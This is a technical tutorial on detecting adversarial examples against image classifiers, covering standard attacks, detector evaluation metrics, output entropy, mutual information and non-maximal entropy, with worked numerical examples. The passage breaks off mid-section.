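# Detecting adversarial examples from output entropy and internal representations

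## Adversarial examples and how a detector is judged

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph, with a few thousand pixel values changed by amounts too small for a person to notice. A network that labelled the original photograph correctly gives the altered one a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and produced one for every network and every image they tried.

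Some defences try to make the model classify the altered input correctly. Others add a detector, which scores each input and rejects it if the score passes a threshold. Many detectors compute the score either from the classifier's output entropy (how evenly it spreads probability over the possible classes) or by comparing the network's internal activations with those for ordinary inputs.

### One image through a classifier

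Most of the early experiments use two small image collections. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, 32 by 32 pixels each. The network receives an MNIST image as a list of 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and a CIFAR-10 image, which has three colour channels, as a list of 3,072.

The network passes this list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector of activations in a hidden layer is the input's representation there; the word usually means the last hidden layer, which has 200 entries in the MNIST network that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked.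 One more matrix turns the representation h into the logits Z, a raw score for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

Z = Wh + b,  pᵢ = exp(Zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ)

A simplified classifier with only three classes, 7, 1 and 9, might give an image of a 7 logits of 5, 2 and 1. Softmax exponentiates these to get 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, then divides each by their total, 158.5. The resulting probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the classifier chooses 7 with a confidence of 0.936. The ratio between two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so a lead of 3 means odds of e³, or about 20 to 1. Adding 100 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because softmax discards the overall level of the logits.

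### The size of a perturbation

Let x be a natural input that the classifier labels l. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call an input x′ adversarial if it is close to x and the classifier gives it a label other than l. The example is targeted if the attacker also chooses the wrong label in advance.

Papers commonly measure how close an adversarial example is to the original input using one of two distances. The L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L∞ distance of 0.1, whereas turning one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both. Papers often state L∞ limits in steps of the 256-level pixel scale, so a limit of 8/255 is about 0.031.

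Carlini and Wagner needed a mean L2 change of 2.05 to fool undefended networks on MNIST, but only 0.169 on CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, the CIFAR-10 change is about 0.003 per value, less than one step of the pixel scale. Both numbers serve as baselines for judging how much a defence increases the change attackers need.

Random changes as small as adversarial ones have almost no effect on a classifier's accuracy. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, the digits became hardly legible, but the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation near 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, and attacks differ mainly in how they search for a direction that causes errors.

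### The standard attacks

The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, takes a single step. It computes the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the input, which gives for each pixel the direction that makes the correct label less likely, and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in that direction:

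x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

They argue that such a crude step works because networks behave almost linearly. If a unit has n inputs with weights of average size m, the step changes its activation by εmn. With 784 inputs, weights around 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the activation changes by about 7.8, although no pixel changes by more than 0.1. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Such high confidence is a problem for any detector that relies on the model being uncertain.

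In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the step many times at a small size and clips each pixel after every step to keep it within ε of its original value. They moved each pixel by 1 per step on the 0–255 scale and took ten steps for ε = 8. The perturbations are finer than those of the one-step attack and fool the classifier more often.

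Projected gradient descent (PGD) is close to BIM but starts from a random point inside the allowed region and can run again from many such points. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this form standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). For some images, they ran it from 100,000 starting points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, from late 2025, still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

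These methods fix the size of the change and then do as much damage as they can within it. The attack from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 paper, usually written C&W, looks instead for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. Its L2 version minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The first term keeps the image close to the original. The second falls as the target's logit rises relative to the highest other logit, and stops falling once the target leads by κ. A binary search sets the constant c, which balances the two terms. The loss uses logits because a loss built on probabilities was almost flat around the clean image and hundreds of thousands of times steeper near the adversarial one, so no single c worked in both places.

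A logit lead of κ means odds of e^κ over the runner-up, so a larger κ makes the classifier more confident in the wrong class. In a low-confidence attack, with κ = 0, the attack stops just past the decision boundary, perhaps at logits of 3.0 for the 7 and 3.1 for the 1. With the logit for the 9 still at 1, the wrong class has a probability of only 0.49. In a high-confidence attack, with κ = 5, the odds over the runner-up are 148 to 1. A detector can do well on one kind of attack and badly on the other.

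The strength of the attack can determine how well a detector performs, even when the attacker knows nothing about the detector. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt a detector by Metzen and colleagues, a small network that takes its input from the classifier's inner layers, and confirmed that it caught 99% of fast gradient sign examples. The best version they could train caught 81% of examples from their stronger C&W attack, but it also rejected 28% of clean images.

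### Why researchers turned to rejection

By 2017, attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had a poor record. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's attacks then succeeded against it on 100% of images. Rejecting an adversarial input seemed easier than classifying it correctly, and within about a year seven papers proposed the ten detection schemes that Carlini and Wagner examined in 2017. Rejection is also useful in practice. The system in *Towards Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) answers "not sure" when the score falls on the wrong side of the threshold, and Pang, Du and colleagues suggest that a semi-autonomous machine could then hand over to a person.

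It is doubtful that detecting adversarial examples is easier than classifying them correctly. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, calls a detector robust on an image up to distance ε if the system labels the clean image correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. Any such detector can be turned into a classifier that has no option to reject and is robust up to ε/2. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and returns the label of that input. If the original input is within ε/2 of the clean image, the search always succeeds, because the clean image is in range. The label is also correct, because any input the search finds lies within ε of the clean image, where the detector accepts only inputs that the system labels correctly.

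The theorem is useful for checking whether a detector's claims are plausible, but it doesn't yield a usable classifier, because the search is far too slow to run for a deep network. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known.

### What the attacker knows

Results for the same detector can differ completely depending on what the attacker knows, and most papers follow the three threat models that Carlini and Wagner set out:

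- An oblivious attacker (they write "zero-knowledge") attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- An adaptive attacker with full knowledge has the detector's parameters as well, and searches for an input that fools the classifier and passes the detector, typically by adding a term for the detector to the loss.

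The limited-knowledge attacker trains a substitute model on separate data, attacks it, and relies on the resulting examples also fooling the original. This often works because adversarial examples made for one network tend to fool others, a property called transferability. The three attackers can be ranked by strength, so a detector that misses the oblivious attacker's examples also fails against the other two, and one that withstands full knowledge also withstands partial knowledge. Success against only an oblivious attacker is therefore the weakest result a paper can report.

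### Rates, curves and thresholds

At a given threshold, a detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Loosening the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate over all possible thresholds, and the AUC is the area under that curve. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, interpret the AUC as the chance that a random adversarial input scores as more suspicious than a random clean one.

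Suppose a detector gives three adversarial inputs scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and four clean inputs scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The adversarial input scores higher in nine of the twelve pairs of one adversarial and one clean input, so the AUC is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches two of the three adversarial inputs and wrongly flags one of the four clean ones. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC below 0.5 means that clean inputs tend to score higher than adversarial ones.

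Accuracy, the share of all inputs that the detector classifies correctly, doesn't show how many errors are missed attacks and how many are false alarms. On a test set that is half adversarial, a detector that catches 20% of attacks and never raises a false alarm has an accuracy of 60%. So does one that catches every attack but rejects 80% of clean inputs, though only the first is worth using. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports a less extreme case on CIFAR-10, where an accuracy of 87.5% combines a true positive rate of 95% with a false positive rate of 20%.

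The AUC has a related fault, since it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) showed how much an average can mislead in a related task, guessing whether an example was in a model's training data. One simple method had a balanced accuracy of 60% but did no better than chance at any false positive rate below 20%. They recommend plotting the ROC curve on logarithmic axes to make the low false positive rates visible.

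Two detection rates are comparable only at the same false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner ask that detector evaluations report at least the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, but some papers allow higher rates. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) sets its threshold so that no more than 5% of legitimate inputs exceed it. It uses only clean data to do this, so the threshold does not depend on which attack the defender expected. *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2022) allows 10% but says the field should tighten this limit.

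### When attacks are rare

Even a 1% false positive rate can be far too high when adversarial inputs are rare. Test sets usually contain about as many adversarial inputs as clean ones, but a deployed system may receive very few. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 inputs are adversarial, and the detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 90 adversarial inputs and wrongly flags 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. On a balanced test set, about 99% of its alarms would be correct.

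| False positive rate | False alarms | All alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 50,085 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 10,089 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,090 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 190 | 47% |

Raising the true positive rate hardly increases the share of alarms that are correct. At a false positive rate of 1%, catching all 100 attacks raises that share only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Axelsson (2000) made this argument about computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, using the example of a site with 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which belong to intrusions. Even a system that catches every intrusion there needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be correct. Drawing on studies of plant operators, Axelsson thought that most people would lose faith in an alarm that was wrong half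 the time.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Ten thousand alarms a day are too many for people to investigate, but may be tolerable if each one only triggers a slower second check. Attackers also partly control the proportion of inputs that are attacks. Someone who can send ten variants of an image, each with an independent 10% chance of evading the detector, gets at least one past it about 65% of the time.

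## Entropy of the output and which way attacks move it

For softmax probabilities p₁ to p_K, the output entropy, or spread of probability over the classes, is

H(p) = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and its maximum is ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. The image of a 7 with probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 has an entropy of 0.27 nats, out of a maximum of 1.10 for three classes. Some papers call the same quantity "logit entropy", although the formula uses probabilities, not logits.

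Entropy is useful for detection only if attacks change it, and the defender must also know the direction of the change. In most of the experiments below, strong attacks lowered entropy, although many detectors rely on attacks raising it.

### Entropy, confidence and the size of the logits

Confidence depends only on the largest probability, whereas entropy depends on all of them. Suppose a ten-class classifier has a confidence of 0.5 on each of two images. On one image it puts the other half of the probability on a single class, and the entropy is 0.69. On the other it spreads that half evenly over nine classes, and the entropy is 1.79. For a confidence of c,

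H = h(c) + (1 − c) · H_rest,  h(c) = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c)

Here H_rest is the entropy among the classes the model did not choose, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. Some detectors use H_rest alone, under the name non-maximal entropy. As c approaches 1, the second term vanishes, so entropy adds little information beyond confidence for very confident predictions. With two classes, H_rest is always 0, so entropy and confidence carry the same information.

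Neither number is enough to work out how large the logits are, because softmax ignores a constant added to every logit. Multiplying the logits does change the output. For example, doubling 5, 2 and 1 to 10, 4 and 2 cuts the entropy from 0.27 to 0.02. Many models control this scale by dividing all logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) shows that entropy falls steadily as the scale of the logits grows, while the chosen class stays the same.

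CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short captions such as "This is a photo of a dog". Its logits are similarities between −1 and 1, divided by a temperature. If the best caption's similarity is 0.05 higher than the next, a temperature of 0.01 gives a logit lead of 5 and odds of about 148 to 1. At a temperature of 0.07, the odds are only about 2 to 1. An entropy threshold in nats that suits one model may therefore be useless for another.

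Changing the temperature can change which of two images looks more suspicious to an entropy detector. Suppose a ten-class classifier gives one image a logit of 4 and nine logits of 0, and gives another image two logits of 10 and eight of 0. The first image has an entropy of 0.72 and the second 0.70. At half the temperature, the first drops to 0.03 and the second to 0.69. The detector's AUC can therefore depend on the temperature. With only two classes it doesn't, because temperature never changes the order of the entropies.

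Entropy also depends on the number of classes. One logit of 10 and nine logits of 0 give an entropy of 0.0045 nats. With 999 logits of 0 instead of nine, the entropy is 0.48 nats, because the 999 small probabilities add up to 4%. Dividing by ln K, where K is the number of classes, puts both results on a scale from 0 to 1, but they still differ by a factor of about 35.

### A worked example with ten classes

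Suppose a classifier gives a clean image a logit of 10 for the correct class and 0 for each of the other nine. The table shows how two detectors treat this image and three attacks. The one-sided detector flags any entropy above 0.5 nats, and the two-sided detector also flags entropy below 0.0001 nats.

| Input | Logits | Confidence | Entropy (nats) | One-sided detector | Two-sided detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
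| Clean image | 10, nine zeros | 0.9996 | 0.0045 | accepts | accepts |
| Low-confidence attack | 6, 6, eight zeros | 0.495 | 0.76 | flags | flags |
| High-confidence attack | 20 on the wrong class, nine zeros | 0.99999998 | 0.0000004 | accepts | flags |
| Attack tuned to the clean value | 10 on the wrong class, nine zeros | 0.9996 | 0.0045 | accepts | accepts |

The direction of the change depends on where the attack stops. If an attack gradually moves the 10 points of logit from the correct class to a wrong one, the entropy rises from 0.0045 at the start to 0.04 when the correct class leads by 8 to 2. It peaks at 0.85 at the decision boundary, where the two classes tie at 5. It then falls symmetrically, to 0.04 when the wrong class leads by 8 to 2 and to 0.0045 at the end.

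The usual rule is one-sided. In *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019) classify an input as clean if its uncertainty is at most τ₀ and as adversarial otherwise. They measure uncertainty by how much the output varies when they randomly sample the network's hidden units. They assume that an adversarial perturbation moves an image off the data manifold, the thin region of input space where natural images are supposed to lie, and that the network is less certain outside that region. When applied to output entropy, a one-sided rule works against attacks that stop near the decision boundary.

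A second threshold, a lower limit on entropy, catches attacks that push entropy unusually low. However, if the defender can tolerate a false positive rate of 1%, the two thresholds together must stay within it. Classifiers also often produce very low entropy on easy clean images, so a lower limit strict enough to catch high-confidence attacks may reject many of these images.

Neither detector stops an attacker who chooses the model's confidence in the wrong class. Carlini and Wagner's attack with κ = 10 produces the last row of the table. Entropy doesn't depend on which class ranks first, so the adversarial image gets the same score as the clean image, and no threshold separates them. A looser match also passes the two-sided detector: with the other nine logits at 0, any lead between about 4.6 and 14 is enough.

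### Measurements on image classifiers

Attacks tend to lower the entropy of the output even when the attacker ignores entropy. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, point out that most attacks either raise the probability of a wrong class or reduce that of the current one. Because the probabilities sum to one, continuing to do either concentrates them and lowers the entropy.

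Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, measured how the error rate varies with output entropy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On clean images, the error rate was low at low entropy and rose as entropy increased. On images altered by PGD, the error rate was high even at very low entropy. They also compared seven attacks, using perturbation limits of 4/255 and 8/255. Most gave low entropy, except for weak attacks such as DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary. Attacks that caused a larger classification loss tended to give lower entropy.

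Part of that correlation comes from using the loss to measure an attack's strength. The loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, so a very large loss means the wrong classes have almost all the probability. With two classes, there is only one wrong class, so the entropy must be low. With ten, the probability could spread over nine wrong classes, but an attack that promotes one of them concentrates the probability there, which also lowers the entropy.

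Attacks also tend to lower output entropy in larger, more recent models. Lu and colleagues attacked CLIP on 16 datasets with PGD, C&W and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. Each ran for 100 steps and could change each pixel value by at most 1/255. Average accuracy fell from 64% to 0.5% under AutoAttack, and all three attacks lowered the entropy on most of the datasets. On those datasets, a detector that flags high entropy would tend to score adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones.

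The way a model is trained can change how attacks affect its entropy. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on adversarial images, penalizing class scores that differed from those of the clean version in pattern or overall size. This counteracted the drop in entropy, but average accuracy on clean images fell to 54%. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares three image classifiers over a range of perturbation sizes. The one trained by reinforcement learning had a higher mean entropy than the two trained on labelled examples, one of which had adversarial training. The proposed explanation is that its gradients are small and keep changing direction, so each PGD step raises the wrong logit by less. The higher entropy helps a detector only if the model's entropy on clean images stays lower, and an attacker who takes more steps may still reach high confidence.

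Attackers can also target entropy directly. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks on a Bayesian neural network, which averages its predictions over many plausible sets of weights. The network was supposed to be certain about MNIST digits and uncertain about notMNIST, a dataset of images of letters. The attacks raised its entropy on the digits and lowered it on the letters, and raising it was easier. Even small perturbations changed the entropy substantially.

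An image can have high output entropy and still be classified correctly. The attack in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) lowers the confidence as far as it can while keeping the prediction correct. Someone could use such an attack to make a one-sided detector reject legitimate images. Some newer detectors take several readings of an image instead of one. For example, *Deep learning models are vulnerable, but adversarial examples are even more vulnerable* (2025) tracks the output's entropy as a mask slides across the image.

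### Ambiguous images and disagreeing models

A classifier's output can have high entropy because the image is ambiguous, like a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, or because the training data prepared the model poorly for that kind of image. Smith and Gal distinguish these causes by checking whether plausible versions of the model agree. They create these versions with dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's units to zero, so the same image gives slightly different probabilities on each pass. Other detectors use the variance of these outputs directly.

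Let p⁽¹⁾ to p⁽ᵀ⁾ be the probabilities from T passes and p̄ their average. The entropy of the average, H(p̄), is the predictive entropy. Subtracting the average entropy of the single passes leaves the mutual information:

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σₜ H(p⁽ᵗ⁾)

Formally, this is how much we would expect to learn about the model's weights from the image's true label. If all versions agree, we learn little from the label about which of them is right, even when they all rate the classes as equally likely. The table shows the calculation for four images, with two passes each, in a classifier of cats and dogs.

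| Image | Probability of "cat" in the two passes | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of the passes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly ambiguous | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Passes contradict each other | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Slightly unclear photograph | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Confident adversarial image | 0.999 and 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

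The first two images have the same predictive entropy but very different mutual information. The last two show that mutual information can work even when an attack has made the model more confident. The adversarial image has lower entropy than the other image but higher mutual information, so only mutual information ranks it as more suspicious.

Mutual information can't exceed the predictive entropy, because it is the predictive entropy minus another entropy, and entropy is never negative. An attack that brings the predictive entropy down to 0.001 nats therefore also brings the mutual information down to 0.001 nats or less. Using mutual information can change the ranking of images whose entropy is moderately low, but it can't flag an image that every version of the model assigns with certainty to the same wrong class.

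Smith and Gal tested the distinction on images halfway between MNIST digits of different classes. They made some by averaging pixels, which gives two overlaid digits unlike anything in the training data. They made the others with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. Averaging the numbers for two digits and rebuilding the image usually gives what looks like a real but ambiguous digit. Entropy was high for both kinds of image, so an entropy detector would raise a false alarm on the ambiguous digits. Mutual information was high for the overlaid digits but low for the ambiguous ones.

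Their larger test used photographs of cats and dogs. They took a ResNet, a common type of image network, that others had trained on the ImageNet collection, and retrained only its last part, with dropout. They averaged 20 passes per image. The clean set contained ordinary test photographs and copies with random noise added. The adversarial set came from BIM, the single-step fast gradient method, and the momentum iterative method, a variant of BIM that carries over part of each earlier step. These are the AUCs with an L∞ limit of ε = 5:

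| Attack | Entropy without dropout | Predictive entropy with dropout | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Momentum iterative | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Fast gradient, one step | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.56 |

Under the two iterative attacks, entropy tended to be lower on adversarial images than on clean ones, the opposite of what detection by high entropy requires. With dropout, an adversarial BIM image had higher entropy than a clean one in only 7% of pairs, so the model was nearly always more confident about the adversarial image. Doubling ε to 10 hardly changed the results for these attacks. Against the single-step attack, no measure did much better than chance. That attack changed the label only about half the time, and the AUC of mutual information fell to 0.50 when only successful cases were counted.

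Smith and Gal suspect that the dataset contains many photographs the model finds ambiguous, which would raise the entropy of the clean set, and the noisy copies may have raised it further. Mutual information did better than entropy, but an AUC of 0.73 means that more than a quarter of the pairs were ranked in the wrong order. A defender who had known the direction in advance could have flagged low entropy instead and reached an AUC of 0.93 against BIM. That rule would fail against an attack that stops at the decision boundary.

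Dropout also captures only part of the model's uncertainty. On MNIST, Smith and Gal found meaningless images that all the dropout versions of the model classified confidently. They suggest that these versions are all variations on one trained solution, and that networks trained from different starting points would differ more. Combining a few such networks removed some of the false confidence.

### Ensembles of separately trained networks

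Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, used ensembles of ten separately trained networks. They attacked one network in the ensemble with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and compared many uncertainty measures as detectors. The comparison included only clean images that the network had classified correctly and attacks that had succeeded.

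The single-step fast gradient attack raised entropy. The entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction was among the best detectors of this attack, and measures of disagreement among the ensemble's members, including mutual information, did worse. PGD lowered the attacked network's own entropy, which made that entropy worse than guessing as a detector. Measures of disagreement detected PGD best.

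The entropy of the averaged prediction rose slightly under PGD, even though the attacked network's entropy fell. To see how this can happen, suppose there are two classes, the attacked network gives the wrong one a probability of 0.999, and the other nine networks still give the correct one 0.999. Each network has an entropy of 0.008, but the average prediction has an entropy of 0.33, of which 0.32 is mutual information. If the attack fooled all ten networks equally well, the mutual information would be zero. Disagreement therefore reveals an attack only if it transfers imperfectly. Schweighofer and colleagues did not attack the whole ensemble, which would take more computation. They expected similar results because adversarial examples transfer well between similar networks.

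They also ran the PGD test with low uncertainty, rather than high, as the sign of an attack. The attacked network's own entropy was then the best detector. They don't recommend it as a defence, because the rule relies on knowing that the attack made the model overconfident. An attacker could make the detector useless by keeping the entropy close to its clean value.

The two studies agree on iterative attacks: the attacked model's entropy falls, and disagreement is the better sign if the defender expects uncertainty to rise. They differ on the single-step attack, where entropy worked for Schweighofer and colleagues and was close to chance for Smith and Gal. Several differences in design could explain this:

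- Smith and Gal's clean set included noisy and misclassified photographs, which tend to have high entropy. Schweighofer and colleagues kept only correctly classified images, which makes a rise in entropy easier to see.
- Smith and Gal's main results include failed attacks, and nearly half of their single-step attacks failed. The other study left such cases out.
- The dropout versions share most of their layers, and Smith and Gal attacked the dropout network itself. In the ensemble, nine of the ten networks were not the target, which gives disagreement a better chance of appearing.

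No experiment has varied these one at a time, so it isn't clear which matters most.

### Attacks that push the logits too far

Some attacks keep optimising long after the model is certain, which raises the top logit but barely changes the confidence or entropy. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) give an example in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*. A ResNet-50 correctly classified a photograph of an arctic fox with a confidence of 0.99 and a top logit of about 20. It classified three adversarial versions as a radio, with top logits of about 100, 500 and 4,000 and a confidence of 1 each time. When the top logit is 100 and the runner-up's is about 10, the runner-up's probability is around 10⁻³⁹, so the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 1.

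Their detector sets an upper limit on the top logit, separately for each class. It takes the correctly classified training images of the class and finds the quartiles Q1 and Q3, the values below which a quarter and three quarters of their logits fall. The limit is

Q3 + k · (Q3 − Q1)

If the quartiles are 15 and 20 and k is 3, the detector flags any image with a top logit above 35. With k = 3, it wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images for any of the five models tested on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, far below the false positive rates that detector papers usually allow. The method needs no adversarial examples for training and almost no compute to run.

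It is less clear how many attacks this catches. For each class, Ozbulak and colleagues generated 500 adversarial examples using BIM and C&W and recorded the highest logit any of them reached. They then calculated the share of the range from zero to that maximum that lies above the limit. The average was 26% on MNIST, 68% on CIFAR-10 and between 75% and 89% on ImageNet, depending on the model. They present these figures as the approximate proportion of adversarial examples detected, but the figures don't show how many examples exceed the limit. If the limit is 50 and the most extreme example reaches 250, the formula gives 80%, even if every other example stays below 50.

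The figures show that attacks can overshoot further on larger images, with the highest logits on ImageNet about 200 times those on MNIST. An attack reaches such values only if it keeps raising the logit, and a low-confidence attack stops well before that. Ozbulak and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the limit can add a constraint that keeps the logit below it, so they propose the method as a first check that takes little compute, before a more thorough detector.

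## Entropy among the classes the model did not choose

When an attack makes a model certain of a wrong class, the other classes share almost no probability, but the way they share it can still give the attack away. Pang and colleagues measure this with non-maximal entropy, which appeared above as H_rest, the entropy of the remaining probabilities after rescaling. If the model chooses its class with confidence c, then

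H_rest = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ,  qᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − c),  summed over the classes not chosen

The entropy among the unchosen classes is 0 if one of them has all the remaining probability. It reaches its maximum, ln(K − 1), if all K − 1 of them share that probability equally. For ten classes, the maximum is ln 9, or 2.20 nats. The detector flags inputs for which this entropy is low.

### The true class as runner-up

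When an attack pushes an image just across a decision boundary, the true class often remains a close second. Suppose the attack stops at a logit of 6 for the wrong class, 5.9 for the true class and 0 for each of the other eight. Exponentiating gives 365 for the true class and 1 for each of the eight, so the true class has 365/373, or 98%, of the probability among the classes the model did not choose. The non-maximal entropy is then about 0.15 nats. For a clean image with a logit of 10 for its class and 0 for the other nine, it is 2.20 nats, the maximum for nine classes.

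The chosen class's logit doesn't affect the non-maximal entropy. Raising that logit from 6 to 20 increases the confidence from 0.52 to 0.999999 but leaves the non-maximal entropy at 0.15, so an attacker can't hide the runner-up just by raising the model's confidence in the wrong class. However, most attacks also lower the true class's logit, which makes the runner-up stand out less. The table uses the earlier example, in which an attack gradually moves 10 points of logit from the true class to a wrong one while the other eight logits stay at 0.

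| True class's logit | Wrong class's logit | Confidence | Output entropy | Non-maximal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.9996 | 0.0045 | 2.20 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.995 | 0.04 | 1.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.995 | 0.04 | 1.77 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.9996 | 0.0045 | 2.20 |

Non-maximal entropy is lowest at the boundary and has fully recovered by the end of the path.

How far the true class falls in the model's ranking depends on the attack. *Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) reports that DeepFool, which stops at the nearest boundary, never pushed the true class out of the top two on MNIST. The fast gradient sign method, at a strength that fooled the network on about 90% of images, pushed the true class out of the top two on 43% of MNIST images and 79% of CIFAR-10 images.

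Attacks that keep going push the true class much further down the model's ranking. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, ran 20-step attacks on a ResNet-50 that distinguishes 1,000 classes. The true class fell to an average rank of 391 with the C&W loss and 753 with the ordinary training loss. It came last with a loss that pushes the true class down without favouring any rival. Another class may still be a strong runner-up, such as a dog breed similar to the one the model chose, but a detector that relies on that runner-up is no longer picking up the image's true class.

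### Why the boundary forces low confidence

Non-maximal entropy depends only on the differences between the unchosen logits. This implies Pang and colleagues' Lemma 1, that non-maximal entropy stays constant along any path that keeps those differences fixed and reaches its maximum exactly where all the unchosen logits are equal.

With three classes and a representation of two numbers, the three decision boundaries meet at a point and divide the plane into three wedges. The logits of classes 2 and 3 are equal along a line inside the wedge for class 1. Non-maximal entropy is highest on this line, at ln 2, and falls with distance from it. An ordinary attack takes the shortest way out of the wedge, which usually leads away from the line. An attacker who has to stay on the line can leave the wedge only through the point where all three wedges meet. The three classes tie at that point, so the model's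 confidence is 1/3.

The same reasoning works for any number of classes. Let m be the runner-up's share of the probability outside the chosen class. At the boundary the chosen class and the runner-up are equally likely, so c = m(1 − c), and therefore

c = m / (1 + m)

If the runner-up has nearly all the remaining probability, m is close to 1 and the model's confidence at the boundary is nearly 1/2. If the unchosen classes are all equally probable, m is 1/(K − 1) and the confidence is 1/K, or 0.10 with ten classes. By Theorem 1, this is the lowest possible confidence at the boundary, and only images with equal unchosen logits reach it.

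A real detector sets an entropy threshold instead of requiring exact equality. With ten classes and a threshold of 2.0 nats, m can be at most 0.35, so an attack that stops at the boundary can pass the entropy test only if its confidence is at most 0.26, which is suspiciously low. Pang and colleagues add that the permitted crossing point is almost always further from the original image than the nearest crossing point. However, they measure that distance between representations, and a large change in representation may need only a small change to the pixels.

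### Training the classifier in reverse

The argument holds only if clean images have nearly equal logits for the unchosen classes, and ordinary training does little to make them so. Its loss, the cross-entropy −ln p_y, depends only on the probability of the true class y. A clean photograph of a cat might get a logit of 10 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 0 for the other eight classes. The loss is 0.02, but the non-maximal entropy is 0.14, slightly lower than in the adversarial example above.

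Pang and colleagues therefore change the training, using what they call reverse cross-entropy:

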